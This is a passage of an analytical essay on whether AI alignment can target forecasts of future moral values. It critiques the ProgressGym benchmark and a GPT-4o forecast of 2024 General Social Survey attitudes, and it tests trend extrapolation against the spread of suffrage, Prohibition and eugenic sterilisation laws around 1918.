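The quadratic can forecast the return of a practice that people have rejected for two centuries. Suppose the judgement that the practice is right scores +1 in one century's model and −1 in each of the next two. The quadratic through these points returns to +1 in the following century and reaches +5 in the one after. A method that looks two centuries ahead would then train the AI system on five copies of the judgement that the practice was right. The opposite sequence, −1, +1, +1, gives −5, as in the mirror example of the two countries.

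### What the predict task counts as progress

Qiu and colleagues call the predict score a "measure of progress". At each step, the software lists the system's similarity to each century. For each century, it takes the highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up the results.

A system whose similarities to three successive centuries are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 scores 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.0, because the highest similarity from each century onwards is 1.0. A system with similarities of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 scores 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. Both systems have the same three similarities, including one perfect match, but the one that perfectly matches the latest century scores almost twice as much.

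Suppose someone loaded the models in reverse order, from the twenty-first century back to the thirteenth. The software would run unchanged. Systems with thirteenth-century values would get the highest scores, and a method that predicted the loss of religious toleration would gain points for it. The formula includes dates and similarities but no measure of whether a value is good.

The benchmark gives a system credit for resembling later centuries at every step, including steps where values got worse. Such steps exist even if values mostly improved over the nine centuries, as many readers will agree they did. Between the fifteenth century and the eighteenth, for example, European states built up the Atlantic slave trade. If the text reflects growing acceptance of that trade, a fifteenth-century system would gain points by accepting it early.

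Another limit of the predict task is that no system can do better than one that holds twenty-first-century values from the start. Qiu and colleagues want AI systems to escape the blind spots of those same values.

### What the experiments found

The best predict score was 31.7 out of 45. It came from a lifelong method, which makes no forecast at all.

| Method | Predict score with RLHF | Predict score with DPO |
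|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, iterative | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Lifelong, independent | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Straight line, one century ahead, iterative | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| Straight line, one century ahead, independent | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Quadratic, two centuries ahead, iterative | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| Quadratic, two centuries ahead, independent | 29.5 | 29.8 |

With DPO, extrapolation lowered the score slightly, and quadratic extrapolation lowered it more than linear extrapolation. With RLHF and a fresh start at each step, extrapolation raised the score considerably, but never to the level of the best DPO result. In the coevolve task, quadratic extrapolation with DPO scored highest, at 39.0 out of 45, just ahead of a lifelong method with RLHF at 38.6.

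The low RLHF figures are hard to interpret. Repeated training sometimes destroyed a system's ability to follow instructions, which kept both extrapolative methods with RLHF from finishing the coevolve task. A round without usable answers counted as zero, so a score of 5.1 may reflect a broken model more than the merits of linear extrapolation. The DPO scores are more stable, but they are within two points of each other, and the results table gives no margins of error.

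It is also doubtful that the predict task measures prediction. Each of the six DPO methods has a predict score between 4.50 and 4.57 times its follow score. If forecasting were a separate skill, this ratio should have varied more between methods. We would expect a nearly constant ratio if the models of different centuries answered the questionnaire so similarly that it hardly mattered which century the software used for comparison.

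Qiu and colleagues report that the historical models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. On worldviews, models of distant centuries usually differed more than models of neighbouring ones. On the five dimensions that include harm and loyalty, the models remained very similar across all nine centuries. The researchers suggest that some basic parts of morality have been stable, but every model began as Llama 3, which could also explain the similarity. They later trained a second set of models, hoping to capture old values better.

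ProgressGym describes its results as "merely exploratory and far from conclusive" and offers hypotheses for others to test. One is that scores either rise steadily or fall steadily as the order of extrapolation increases. They did so in seven of ten settings, against about three expected by chance, but the paper warns that this hypothesis was formed from the same data. Even if it holds, it would not show that forecasting helps, because steadily falling scores support it as much as steadily rising ones. All the experiments used the smaller models because the larger ones needed more computing power than the team had.

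The experiments therefore give little reason to think that extrapolating the historical record works better than following it. They also don't give much reason to think it works worse, because better historical models might change the ranking, though they would not change what counts as progress under the score.

### The claim of value neutrality

The paper describes its approach to moral progress as "strictly value-neutral", with no prior assumption about the direction of that progress. It presents this neutrality as a safeguard against misuse. A team that wrote its own moral opinions into the scoring could give them unearned authority by calling them "progress".

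An appendix seems to contradict the claim. It defines each dimension by the likelihood of one designated answer, which the researchers say they always formulated to be the "progressively-inclined" one. The label fits some questions badly. For the question about team players, the answer that takes loyalty seriously is to put the team before self-expression, which few people would call progressive.

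The coding is less of a problem than the label suggests, however. A system scores points for resembling a particular century's model, whatever answers that model gave, and not for giving the designated answers themselves. If later centuries had become more deferential to authority, deference would have scored well. To that extent, ProgressGym correctly claims not to have fixed in advance which values would count as progress.

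ProgressGym does treat later values as better. This is also an evaluative standard, and it is less plausible than most that philosophers defend, since it counts any change that happened as an improvement. Removing the "progressively-inclined" label would leave this standard in place.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates three problems that ProgressGym does not distinguish. The normative problem is to decide what an AI system should aim at. The epistemic problem is to find out what people want and what actions will lead to. The dynamic problem is to cope with an aim that changes over time. ProgressGym's follow task deals with the epistemic and dynamic problems. Its predict task appears to deal with the normative problem as well, but only because it treats people's future values as the right aim.

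### What came after

Qiu and colleagues released their text, questions and 36 versions of the historical models, and invited other teams to submit methods. Outside interest seems to have been modest. By May 2025, the code repository of PKU-Alignment (2024), the Peking University group behind the project, had 22 stars from other users and had not changed since March. The group's public ranking of methods, *ProgressGym-LeaderBoard*, at one point displayed a runtime error.

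ProgressGym's lead author, Tianyi Alex Qiu, later became more interested in how AI influences its users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), discussed in a later section, stud​ies the feedback between human and AI beliefs. A short Foresight Institute profile, *Tianyi Alex Qiu*, describes his focus as AI alignment that improves people's search for truth and their moral progress.

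A newer paper from Google DeepMind, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), models changing norms by simulating a thousand people, each with a personal AI assistant. Each person's values are a point in a sixty-dimensional space. Another point represents the values that work best in current social conditions, and people do better the closer they are to it. Because this point moves, an assistant that holds its user to old values makes the user worse off. The paper proposes "adaptive alignment", which weakens the assistant's pull on its user's values when the user falls behind the change and restores it once the user has caught up.

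In the simulations, the best point moves partly by a random walk, so an assistant does well if it lets its user keep pace with undirected drift. The model cannot represent a change that people ought to resist, because it defines the best values as wherever the point has moved. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model "does not distinguish between adaptive and harmful drift", and give the erosion of human rights protections as an example of a harmful shift. They add that in such a case, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect them.

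ProgressGym and the DeepMind model were built for different purposes, but both take their direction from outside the system, ProgressGym from the order of the centuries and the DeepMind model from the moving environment.

### Moral reasoning as an alternative

Qiu and colleagues did not think data alone would be enough. In an appendix, they propose a second approach, in which AI systems would help with moral philosophy instead of forecasting opinion. Their main reason is that a forecast can only strengthen or weaken concepts already in the data, whereas new concepts seem to have driven much of the moral progress in history. The term "sexual harassment", for example, came into use in the 1970s. A pollster in 1960 had no series of answers about it to extrapolate, although many women could have described the behaviour.

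Qiu's unsuccessful funding application, *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, divides this path in two. AI systems could reason about moral questions themselves, or they could ask people Socratic questions and leave the conclusions to them. Qiu also hopes for a training method that would converge on "perfect moral progress" given enough computing power. But nobody could recognise such a method without first knowing what would make moral progress perfect.

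Moral reasoning can give grounds for rejecting a trend, which even a better-fitted curve cannot do. In country B, where support for a minority's right to hold office was falling, a reasoning system could examine why people want to exclude the minority. It might find that they believe a false rumour about the minority's loyalty, or that their argument would also justify excluding the majority.

Somebody still has to judge whether the system's arguments are good. A model trained on present-day text may favour arguments that present-day readers find convincing, and so reproduce the blind spots that the project was meant to remove. But critics can dispute an argument's stated premises, whereas the quadratic that brings back a rejected practice has no premise about that practice for them to dispute.

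Qiu and colleagues suggest combining the two paths, but ProgressGym has no task for moral reasoning and they report no experiment on it. The existing scores would not suit such a task, because a system that reasoned its way to better values than those of any century in the collection would lose points for departing from the historical record.

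## GPT-4o's forecast of American attitudes for 2024

ProgressGym tested its methods on past centuries, using models trained on modern text. Forecasting a survey that nobody has taken yet is a cleaner test. Max Ghenis of PolicyEngine, a policy-modelling organisation, ran one in the working paper *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (2026). He treats AI alignment as partly a forecasting problem. He argues that researchers can measure how accurately a model forecasts opinion, whereas nobody can calculate what ideally rational people would want.

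*Simulating Values*, a chapter of his online book *Society in Silico*, proposes that researchers first check forecasts against past surveys, then project human values about a century ahead and use the projection "as an alignment target".

### The clean test

The data come from the General Social Survey (GSS), which the research organisation NORC has run since 1972. One question asks whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. Ghenis instructed GPT-4o to act as a social scientist in 2021 and gave it the percentage of respondents who answered "not wrong at all" in six years: 11 in 1973, 13 in 1990, 29 in 2000, 42 in 2010, 57 in 2018 and 62 in 2021. He then asked for the percentage in 2024. The model's training data ended in October 2023. NORC collected the answers between April and December 2024,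 according to *America's Social Mirror* (2025), so the model could not have seen the result.

GPT-4o predicted 69 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 66 to 72. The actual figure was 54.7 per cent.

Repeating the 2021 figure would have given an error of 7 points, half of GPT-4o's 14. A straight line fitted to all six figures gives about 61 per cent, also closer to the actual result. GPT-4o seems to have continued the steeper recent rise, since extending the change from 2018 to 2021 gives 67 per cent. The prompt named the question, so the model could also draw on training data about gay rights, but it still did not predict the fall.

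GPT-4o's other forecast in this test was that 73 per cent of Americans would support legal marijuana, with a 90 per cent interval from 70 to 76. The actual figure was 68.5 per cent, again outside the interval. Ghenis reports that 90 per cent intervals from both language models and statistical methods contained the true figure only 40 to 50 per cent of the time.

The raw answer counts in the General Social Survey's table *homosex* give the same percentages as Ghenis for all six years, so he probably did not apply the survey's weights, which correct for some groups being more likely to respond. Leaving out the weights makes little difference in 2021, for which Demo Memo (2022) reports 61 per cent. The table ends in 2022, when 61 per cent answered "not wrong at all". Ghenis's book chapter puts the 2022 figure at 72 per cent and so describes a fall of 17 points by 2024, more than twice the real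 one.

### Sixteen questions, from 2010 to 2024

In a separate test, an older model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, forecast the 2024 answers to sixteen GSS questions from their 2010 levels. These include the question on legal marijuana but not the one on same-sex relations. The model's average error was 6.4 points, against 9.2 for a forecast of no change. This test is less reliable because the model's training data ran to September 2021 and may have included survey results from most of the period.

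Ghenis writes that the model predicted the direction of change correctly on 15 of the 16 questions, but his table shows two misses. The model predicted a slight fall in opposition to the death penalty, which rose from 32 to 40 per cent, and a rise in the share of people calling themselves liberal, which stayed at 29 per cent. Its 14 correct predictions are only one more than a forecaster would have made by always predicting a move towards the answer that Ghenis codes as liberal, because 13 of the questions moved that way.

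Social trust is one of the two declines in the table. The share of Americans who said that most people can be trusted fell from 33 to 25 per cent, and the model predicted 31. It underestimated the fall, as it did most of the rises, but it extended the loss of trust by the same method it used for growing support for abortion rights or legal marijuana. Some people may have had good reason to become less trusting, but few designers would want an AI system to help a society become more suspicious because trust was already falling.

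Ghenis also says that language models beat linear extrapolation and other statistical methods by a factor of 2.2. In the table in Society in Silico, that factor applies to the comparison with the historical mean, which forecasts trends poorly. GPT-4o's average error in the table is 4.8 points, against 7.2 for linear extrapolation, a factor of 1.5. Ghenis gives both the 2021 and 2024 figures for six questions. Repeating the 2021 figures for those questions would have given an average error of 3.3 points. The six questions are not the full set, but they suggest that a forecast of no change is hard to beat over three years.

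### Whether the fall is noise

Ghenis argues that the 2024 result may be a short-term fluctuation. Acceptance of same-sex relations rose by 51 points in the 48 years to 2021. He calls that rise robust and the later fall noise. He says the fall may be due to NORC's change in survey methods or to the polarised 2024 election year, when politicians campaigned on LGBTQ issues.

The fall of more than 6 points is too large to be sampling error. About 2,250 people gave a usable answer in 2022. If a similar number did so in 2024, the sampling error in the difference between the two surveys would typically be about 1.5 points, or perhaps 2 after allowing for NORC's sampling by area.

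The change of method is a weak explanation too. Ghenis suggests that people answer sensitive questions more candidly on the web, and he describes the 2022 and 2024 surveys as primarily web-based. But *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) reports that 46 per cent of the 2022 respondents answered on the web and 44 per cent face to face. Only the 2021 survey had no face-to-face interviews, so if candour on the web lowered acceptance, 2021 should have been the low point rather than the peak. NORC's *What's New in 2024* says that the 2024 survey repeated the 2022 design, so most of the fall happened while the method stayed the same. NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* also lists the question among those whose answers are less likely to depend on how the survey is conducted.

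Comparisons with surveys from before the pandemic are less reliable. NORC warns that changes since 2021 may partly reflect new methods. The preprint *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* compared answers to 143 attitude questions and found that face-to-face and telephone answers were closer to the 2016–2018 results on 70 per cent of them. The mix of respondents also affects the size of the fall in acceptance. Holding party constant would probably make the overall fall smaller, since acceptance fell by 5 points among Democrats, 2 among independents and 7 among Republicans. Holding age constant would make it larger, since acceptance fell by 7 to 10 points in every age group.

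If the election-year explanation is right, acceptance should have recovered by now. Gallup (2026) asks every year whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable and whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid. It interviews people by telephone, so NORC's move to the web cannot have affected its results.

| Year | GSS: same-sex relations "not wrong at all" (%) | Gallup: relations morally acceptable (%) | Gallup: marriages should be valid (%) |
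|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 42 | 52 | 44 |
| 2018 | 57 | 67 | 67 |
| 2021 | 62 | 69 | 70 |
| 2022 | 61 | 71 | 71 |
| 2023 | – | 64 | 71 |
| 2024 | 55 | 64 | 69 |
| 2025 | – | 64 | 68 |
| 2026 | – | 62 | 65 |

Moral acceptance of gay and lesbian relations fell before the 2024 election year and had not recovered by May 2026. The 2026 figure has a margin of error of 5 points, so the latest drop is weak evidence by itself, but four consecutive readings between 62% and 64% are stronger evidence of a decline. In *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), Gallup attributes most of the change to Republicans, whose acceptance has dropped 21 points since 2022.

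Human forecasters made the same mistake as GPT-4o. After the 2023 result, *Backlash of Homophobia?* (2023), a post on Allen Downey's blog, predicted that Gallup's next figure would be at least 3 points higher. It gave some good statistical reasons, including that the 2022 figure had been unusually high, but it also based the forecast on a view about the direction of moral history: "In general, the moral circle expands". The next figure was 64 per cent, the same as in 2023.

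The post also relied on older people dying and younger, more accepting people replacing them. That replacement still favours a recovery, since 81 per cent of Americans under 35 call gay and lesbian relations acceptable, compared with 48 per cent of those aged 55 and over. But young people can change their minds, and in the GSS, acceptance among people under 30 fell from 79 per cent in 2021 to 69 per cent in 2024.

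The 48-year rise was also less steady than it sounds. By the GSS's raw counts, acceptance fell from 16 per cent in 1976 to 12 per cent in 1987, and nearly all of the rise came after 1990. A forecaster in 1987 who extended the previous decade would have predicted still less acceptance, just before a very large increase. The present fall may end in the same way. Neither series shows whether it will, because neither records why people changed their minds. (Forecasts based on argument advantage, a measure of how well moral arguments support an opinion, try to supply such a reason, and a later section examines them.)

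### Whether the fall is regress

Someone who thinks that same-sex relations are harmless will call the fall regress however long it lasts, while someone who thinks such relations are wrong will call it a partial recovery from decades of regress. More surveys will help settle whether the fall lasts, but these two people will still disagree about whether it is good.

For the first person, GPT-4o's mistaken forecast was a better moral guide than an accurate one would have been. A system that aimed for the forecast 69 per cent would have been more accepting than the public. With a perfect forecast, it would have aimed for 54.7 per cent and been less accepting than a system that copied the 2021 survey. The better-calibrated forecasts Ghenis calls for would be useful for many purposes, but here they would have moved the target in what this person considers the wrong direction.

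Ghenis recommends that AI alignment target robust long-term patterns rather than short-term fluctuations, which makes persistence the standard. He describes the loss of social trust as a long-term erosion, so by this rule an AI system should aim for less social trust.

Some newer trends are also downward. The share of Americans who call changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 46 per cent in 2021 to 38 per cent in 2026, and a straight line through Gallup's five readings reaches about 33 per cent in 2030. Americans disagree sharply about whether this change is progress or regress.

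### Forecasting what people would value under better conditions

Ghenis's main reply is that alignment should not depend on what people will think in a particular year. He would rather forecast what humanity would value after extended reflection in a society where nobody lacks material goods and people have good information, time and institutions for deliberation, and freedom from political manipulation. He expects the long liberal trend to continue under these conditions.

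Ghenis cites as evidence the work of the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that as societies become materially secure, people care less about order and survival and more about autonomy and tolerance. In the 2024 GSS, 43 per cent of people in the lowest income quarter accepted same-sex relations, compared with 67 per cent in the highest. Ghenis treats this 24-point gap as a sign of how far opinion could move if everyone became richer, but he grants that education or city life might explain it instead. In Gallup's 2026 figures, acceptance was lowest in the middle income group, at 55 per cent of people in households earning between $50,000 and $100,000, compared with 59 per cent of those earning less and 75 per cent of those earning more.

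Even if income did cause the difference, a designer would have to decide when richer people's views are a good guide. Suppose richer people are also less willing to tax large fortunes. The same method would then forecast that abundance will turn everyone against such taxes. Many people would reject that view as self-interested, but accept richer people's view of same-sex relations as the result of security and education. The survey does not distinguish these cases, so the designer needs a view about which effects of wealth improve moral judgement.

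The condition about manipulation has a similar problem. Ghenis discounts the recent fall partly because political mobilisation may have caused it, but campaigners also worked for the earlier rise. Zeale reports that the psychologist Tessa Charlesworth and a co-author describe that rise as happening alongside larger Pride parades and legal recognition. An opponent of gay rights could call those campaigns manipulation and the recent fall a return to honest opinion. To reject this reading, a designer has to explain why one side persuaded people and the other manipulated them, perhaps by examining whether each side's claims were true.

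Choosing reflection and good information as the conditions is itself an evaluative standard. Many constructivists would accept this attractive standard, but other people would choose different conditions, such as a life of religious discipline, and would expect different values to result. Conditional forecasts also lose much of forecasting's appeal. Ghenis lists testability as its first advantage over philosophical idealisation, but NORC cannot survey a post-scarcity society, so no result like the one for 2024 could show that a forecast about it was wrong.

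Ghenis concedes much of this. He calls the choice of conditions inherently political and notes that a forecast for a society with persistent inequality and polarised media would produce different values. In his book chapter, he raises the objection that "reflection" brings in hidden value assumptions and answers, "Fair critique." He writes in the working paper that forecasts should inform democratic deliberation but have no normative authority over alignment decisions. He recommends that developers publish their assumptions, give the public a say in choosing the conditions, and be forbidden to override people's present preferences based on a forecast without a democratic mandate.

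Even with those limits, a developer could use a forecast as a warning that a norm the system treats as settled is likely to change. The forecast could not serve as the alignment target that the book chapter proposes, because, according to the paper, forecasts lack the authority to determine what a system should aim for.

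## Women's suffrage, Prohibition and eugenic sterilisation as seen from 1918

GPT-4o's forecast could be tested over only three years. Older reforms show what can happen to a trend over a longer period, and at the end of 1918 three of them were spreading from one American state to the next. Suffragists were campaigning for women's right to vote, and the Anti-Saloon League for Prohibition, a ban on making and selling alcohol. Eugenicists, who hoped to improve human heredity by controlling who had children, were persuading states to sterilise people they considered unfit. Most people today regard women's suffrage as progress and compulsory sterilisation as a serious wrong, and they disagree about Prohibition. Someone extrapolating the trends in 1918 could not have relied on these judgments.

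### State laws up to 1918

The suffrage figures below count the states that let women vote in all elections, as listed in the Center for American Women and Politics' *Women's Suffrage in the U.S. by State* (2014). The Prohibition figures come from *Enactment of State Prohibition Laws, 1851-1924* and count each law from the year it passed, though many took effect a year or two later. The sterilisation figures come from Harry Laughlin's *Eugenical Sterilization in the United States* (1922). Laughlin campaigned for these laws, but Wellerstein, in *States of Eugenics* (2011), considers him a sharp observer of legislation, though unreliable on the science.

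| End of year | Women's suffrage | Prohibition | Sterilisation law passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 1900 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 1906 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 1908 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 1910 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 1912 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 1914 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| 1916 | 11 | 23 | 13 |
| 1918 | 15 | 32 | 15 |

All three movements had suffered setbacks. Women in New Jersey voted in large numbers until 1807, when the legislature limited the vote to white men. No state adopted full women's suffrage between 1896 and 1910, and Apple's newspaper history of the campaign lists defeats in South Dakota, Kansas, Massachusetts and California during the 1890s.

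An earlier wave of prohibition had already collapsed. Thirteen states and territories passed bans between 1851 and 1855, and a forecaster in 1855 might well have expected the rest to follow. By 1880 only three of the thirteen still had their bans, and by 1906 only Maine did.

Judges had slowed the spread of sterilisation. By the end of 1918, courts had struck down the laws of New Jersey, New York, Michigan and Nevada, which left eleven of the fifteen state laws standing. Indiana had not enforced its law since a new governor took office in 1909.

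### Forecasts for 1928

Suppose a forecaster used only the figures for 1908 and 1918. The number of states with women's suffrage rose from 4 to 15 out of 48, so a straight line would add another 11 by 1928, for a total of 26. A logistic curve instead multiplies the odds (the number of states that have adopted a reform divided by the number that have not) by the same factor each decade. The odds rose from 4/44 to 15/33, a factor of 5. Another factor of 5 gives odds of 75/33, or about 33 states.

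| Reform | 1908 | 1918 | Straight line, 1928 | Logistic curve, 1928 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's suffrage | 4 | 15 | 26 | 33 |
| Prohibition | 8 | 32 | 48 | 46 |
| Sterilisation | 1 | 15 | 29 | 44 |

Suffrage and sterilisation had reached the same number of states, but sterilisation had spread faster, so both methods gave sterilisation better prospects. A designer who wanted a system to adopt the values of 1928 early would have made it more confident about sterilisation than about votes for women.

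The forecaster could have avoided this result by counting only laws that had survived in court. Eleven sterilisation laws stood at the end of both 1913 and 1918, so the forecast would have been no growth. But women's suffrage had stalled for fourteen years before it spread again, and a forecaster in 1909 who took a stall as a bad sign would have predicted that suffrage would not spread further.

### What happened next

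Both curves underestimated women's suffrage because neither allowed for a constitutional amendment, which binds every state at once. The Nineteenth Amendment, ratified in 1920, forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of sex, although southern states still kept most Black women from voting by the same means they already used against Black men.

Prohibition became national even sooner. The states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment in January 1919, and the ban took effect a year later. A pro-Prohibition statement, reproduced in Distillery Trail's *Which States Were the First to Ratify the 18th Amendment*, called it "the greatest victory for moral reform in America since the Declaration of Independence". Support then declined. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923, and nine states did the same in 1932 alone. National Prohibition ended in 1933 after nearly fourteen years (Andrews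 2015, *10 Things You Should Know About Prohibition*). A forecaster who extrapolated the trend in 1918 could have correctly predicted that Prohibition would be in force in 1928, but would have been badly wrong to expect the same for 1934.

Sterilisation spread much as the curves predicted, though more slowly than the logistic one. According to Lombardo's *Eugenic Sterilization Laws*, 33 states had such laws at one time or another. The turning point was *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the United States Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law. Officials had chosen Carrie Buck, a seventeen-year-old with a child born outside marriage, as the first person to sterilise under it. They said she, her mother and her baby were all mentally deficient. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed, writing that "three generations of imbeciles are enough".

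The factual claims in the case were false. Buck had become pregnant because a relative of her foster parents raped her, and her daughter later made the honour roll at school. To make sure the law survived, Buck's own lawyer was secretly working with the lawyer for the institution that held her.

States reported 3,233 sterilisations by the beginning of 1921, almost 80 per cent of them in California. The total for 1907 to 1964 was 63,643, including 20,108 in California. Wellerstein calls such figures misleadingly precise, since many operations went unreported, but thinks the order of magnitude is right. About 95 per cent of the recorded operations therefore took place too late for a forecaster in 1918 to have studied them.

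Other countries copied the laws. Nazi Germany's 1933 law borrowed from a model statute that Laughlin had written, and led to the sterilisation of more than 350,000 people. Agreement across countries, discussed in a later section as possible evidence of progress, would have counted in favour of eugenics in those years.

Repudiating eugenic sterilisation took much longer than repealing Prohibition. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the Supreme Court struck down a law for sterilising repeat criminals because it applied to someone who stole chickens three times but not to someone who embezzled three times. The Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*, and states continued to sterilise people in institutions until the mid-1970s. Virginia's governor apologised in 2002, and North Carolina and Virginia later voted to compensate survivors.

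### Eugenics as a progressive cause

Eugenicists did not think they were reversing moral progress. The review *Eugenics and Involuntary Sterilization* (2015) reports that members of the Progressive movement, which also fought corruption and child labour, embraced eugenic ideas. California's 1909 sterilisation law passed one chamber by 21 votes to 1 and the other by 41 to 0, as the eugenicist Paul Popenoe recorded in his article *The Progress of Eugenical Sterilization*.

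Harry Olson, the chief justice of Chicago's municipal court, wrote the introduction to Laughlin's book. He argued for eugenics on scientific grounds, saying that the rediscovery of Mendel's laws of heredity had revealed the causes of mental and physical defects. He also quoted the economist Irving Fisher, who called eugenics "the highest form of patriotism and humanitarianism" and promised lower taxes and less crime. Laughlin presented sterilisation as a public health measure like quarantine and compulsory vaccination, and Holmes later accepted the comparison with vaccination.

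Some doctors believed they were helping their patients. Fred Clark, who ran the state hospital in Stockton, California, reported in 1924 that vasectomies had improved the mental condition of many of the men there. From the late 1930s, supporters argued that sterilisation protected vulnerable women from unwanted pregnancy.

Laughlin also listed common objections to the existing laws, the first of which was that they were "in advance of public opinion". A reformer might consider that a merit, and the phrase would also describe a system that forecasts moral change.

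The forecaster therefore could not have used educated support to tell which reforms were moral progress and which were drift or regress. The movements even shared supporters. According to The Christian Century's *Dry country*, the Anti-Saloon League led a coalition of suffragists, progressives, industrialists and southern Democrats.

### Abolition in Britain, and how to judge a change by its causes

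Several philosophers propose judging a moral change by how it came about. A process marker is an observable feature of that history, such as whether the people affected were heard. Elizabeth Anderson developed her version of this approach largely from the abolition of slavery, and the British campaign is one of her main cases.

The course of British abolition would have been hard to forecast. According to HistPhil (2023), a blog on the history of philanthropy, no one at the time could have predicted how quickly the movement would spread. Within a few years, antislavery groups were flooding Parliament with petitions, and people of different classes and religions were boycotting sugar grown by enslaved workers. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution then halted the campaign. It revived in the early nineteenth century, and Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in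 1833.

Anderson opens a lecture on this history with John Newton, who took part in the slave trade. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade. He came to regard it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

Elizabeth Anderson thinks that powerful people reason badly about arrangements that benefit them, and that better arguments alone seldom correct this. In *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, a podcast interview from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, she gives the example of the French philosopher Condorcet. He opposed slavery and wanted women to have equal rights at once, but he would have kept most enslaved people in slavery for decades, partly to spare their owners from ruin. Anderson attributes the difference to bias.

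Anderson's remedy is contention from below, in which the people a norm harms make it hard for the powerful to carry on as usual. American slaveholders claimed that the people they enslaved were happier than factory workers in the North. Anderson replies that enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while no free workers went south and asked to be enslaved. She treats each escape, broken tool and unauthorised absence as evidence that the enslaved did not accept the system.

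Anderson also favours "experiments in living", in which a society tries a new norm and sees whether people can live with it. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried systems of free labour after slavery. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she argues that such experiments are more likely to correct bias when everyone affected helps to design and interpret them. She compares these techniques to the controls in a medical trial, which make a conclusion more reliable but don't guarantee that it is true.

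The British case fits her account less well than the American one. Animal Charity Evaluators, which studied the campaign for lessons about advocacy, found that enslaved people had only a limited role in the British movement before 1807. Opponents of abolition talked about slave uprisings far more than supporters did. Kelly, in *Anti-slavery movement, Britain*, looks at a longer period and treats the resistance of enslaved people as part of the movement from the beginning. On either account, most of the people who petitioned Parliament did so on behalf of others.

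In *Moral Progress* (2021), Philip Kitcher reaches a similar view by treating morality as a way of solving problems that arise when people live together. In his examples, a group complained of its treatment long before anyone with power took the complaint seriously. He proposes to test a change by comparing the discussion behind it with an ideal one that includes everyone affected, relies on no identifiable factual errors, and takes place among people who try to understand each other's situation.

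In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell ask why bad norms survive. Some benefit an elite, which defends them by force and by spreading ideas that make them look natural. Others rest on false beliefs, such as the belief that cutting girls' genitals is good for their health. Some persist even though they benefit nobody, because the first person to abandon them would suffer severely. For example, a man who refused a duel faced disgrace even if everyone privately thought duelling absurd. Buchanan and Powell conclude that a norm's survival is no evidence that it does any good.

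They also use eugenics as a case study of regress. Eugenicists believed that poverty, crime and drunkenness came from simple hereditary traits, and that people with these traits were having so many children that civilisation was in danger. People who believe there is an emergency will accept violations of rights that they would normally reject. Eugenic writers added to the fear by comparing their targets to vermin and sewage, and the public deferred to experts who held the same mistaken beliefs.

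### Scoring the three reforms

These accounts share three markers of progress. A change is more likely to be progress if it corrects factual errors, if the people affected were heard, and if it did not come about through coercion or self-serving bias. The scores below are judgements made with hindsight, and historians could dispute several of them.

| Marker | Women's suffrage | Prohibition | Sterilisation |
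|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected factual errors | Mostly yes | Mixed | No |
| Gave the people affected a hearing | Mostly yes | Mixed | No |
| Free from coercion and self-serving bias | Mostly yes | Mixed | No |

By 1918, women's suffrage had been tested in practice. Women in Wyoming had had the vote since 1869, and Helton's *Woman Suffrage in the West* describes western women's decades of experience of voting and holding public office. Opponents who predicted disaster could look at the results. Women led the campaign, although some women campaigned against it, and the men who passed the laws were giving up part of their own power. The campaign's main flaw was that some white suffragists argued that their votes would offset those of Black and immigrant men.

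Prohibitionists were right that alcohol caused a great deal of violence, illness and poverty, and many of the women who campaigned for the ban had good reason to know it. But the campaigners overestimated how well a ban would work, which they should have realized from the failure of the earlier state laws. Drinkers could vote against Prohibition, but not on equal terms. The Christian Century reports that the Anti-Saloon League hurried to win its amendment before the 1920 census gave more seats in Congress to the cities, where many immigrants lived.

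Sterilisation fails on every marker. Its supporters were mistaken about heredity, and the people they planned to sterilise were mostly shut away in institutions. Self-interest also played a part, since Virginia passed its law partly to reduce the cost of its institutions and partly to protect doctors from malpractice suits.

The markers therefore separate women's suffrage from sterilisation, which the counts of states did not. It is harder to tell whether their result for Prohibition is correct, because people still disagree about the right answer. Repeal doesn't settle the matter, since a society can abandon a good policy. Prohibition's mixed score is at least consistent with that disagreement.

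The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the philosophers chose their markers after studying abolition, eugenics and similar cases, and already knew which changes they approved of. Another three well-known cases add little. For a stronger test, historians could score dozens of obscure reforms without being told how each one turned out, though someone would still have to judge which of those reforms were good.

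### What a learner could have measured in 1918

Between 1907 and 1918, 29 states adopted Prohibition, 18 by popular vote and the rest by act of the legislature. The only popular vote on sterilisation in Laughlin's chronology took place in Oregon in 1913, when voters rejected the law. Oregon's legislature passed a new sterilisation law in 1917.

By the end of 1918, courts had ruled on the sterilisation laws of six states and found five of them unconstitutional. Iowa, one of the five, replaced its law before the US Supreme Court dealt with the case. New Jersey's supreme court set aside an order by the state's board of examiners to sterilise Alice Smith, who lived in a state institution for people with epilepsy. The number of new laws made the trend look strong, but a learner that gave extra weight to proceedings in which the people affected had a lawyer would have had reason to doubt it.

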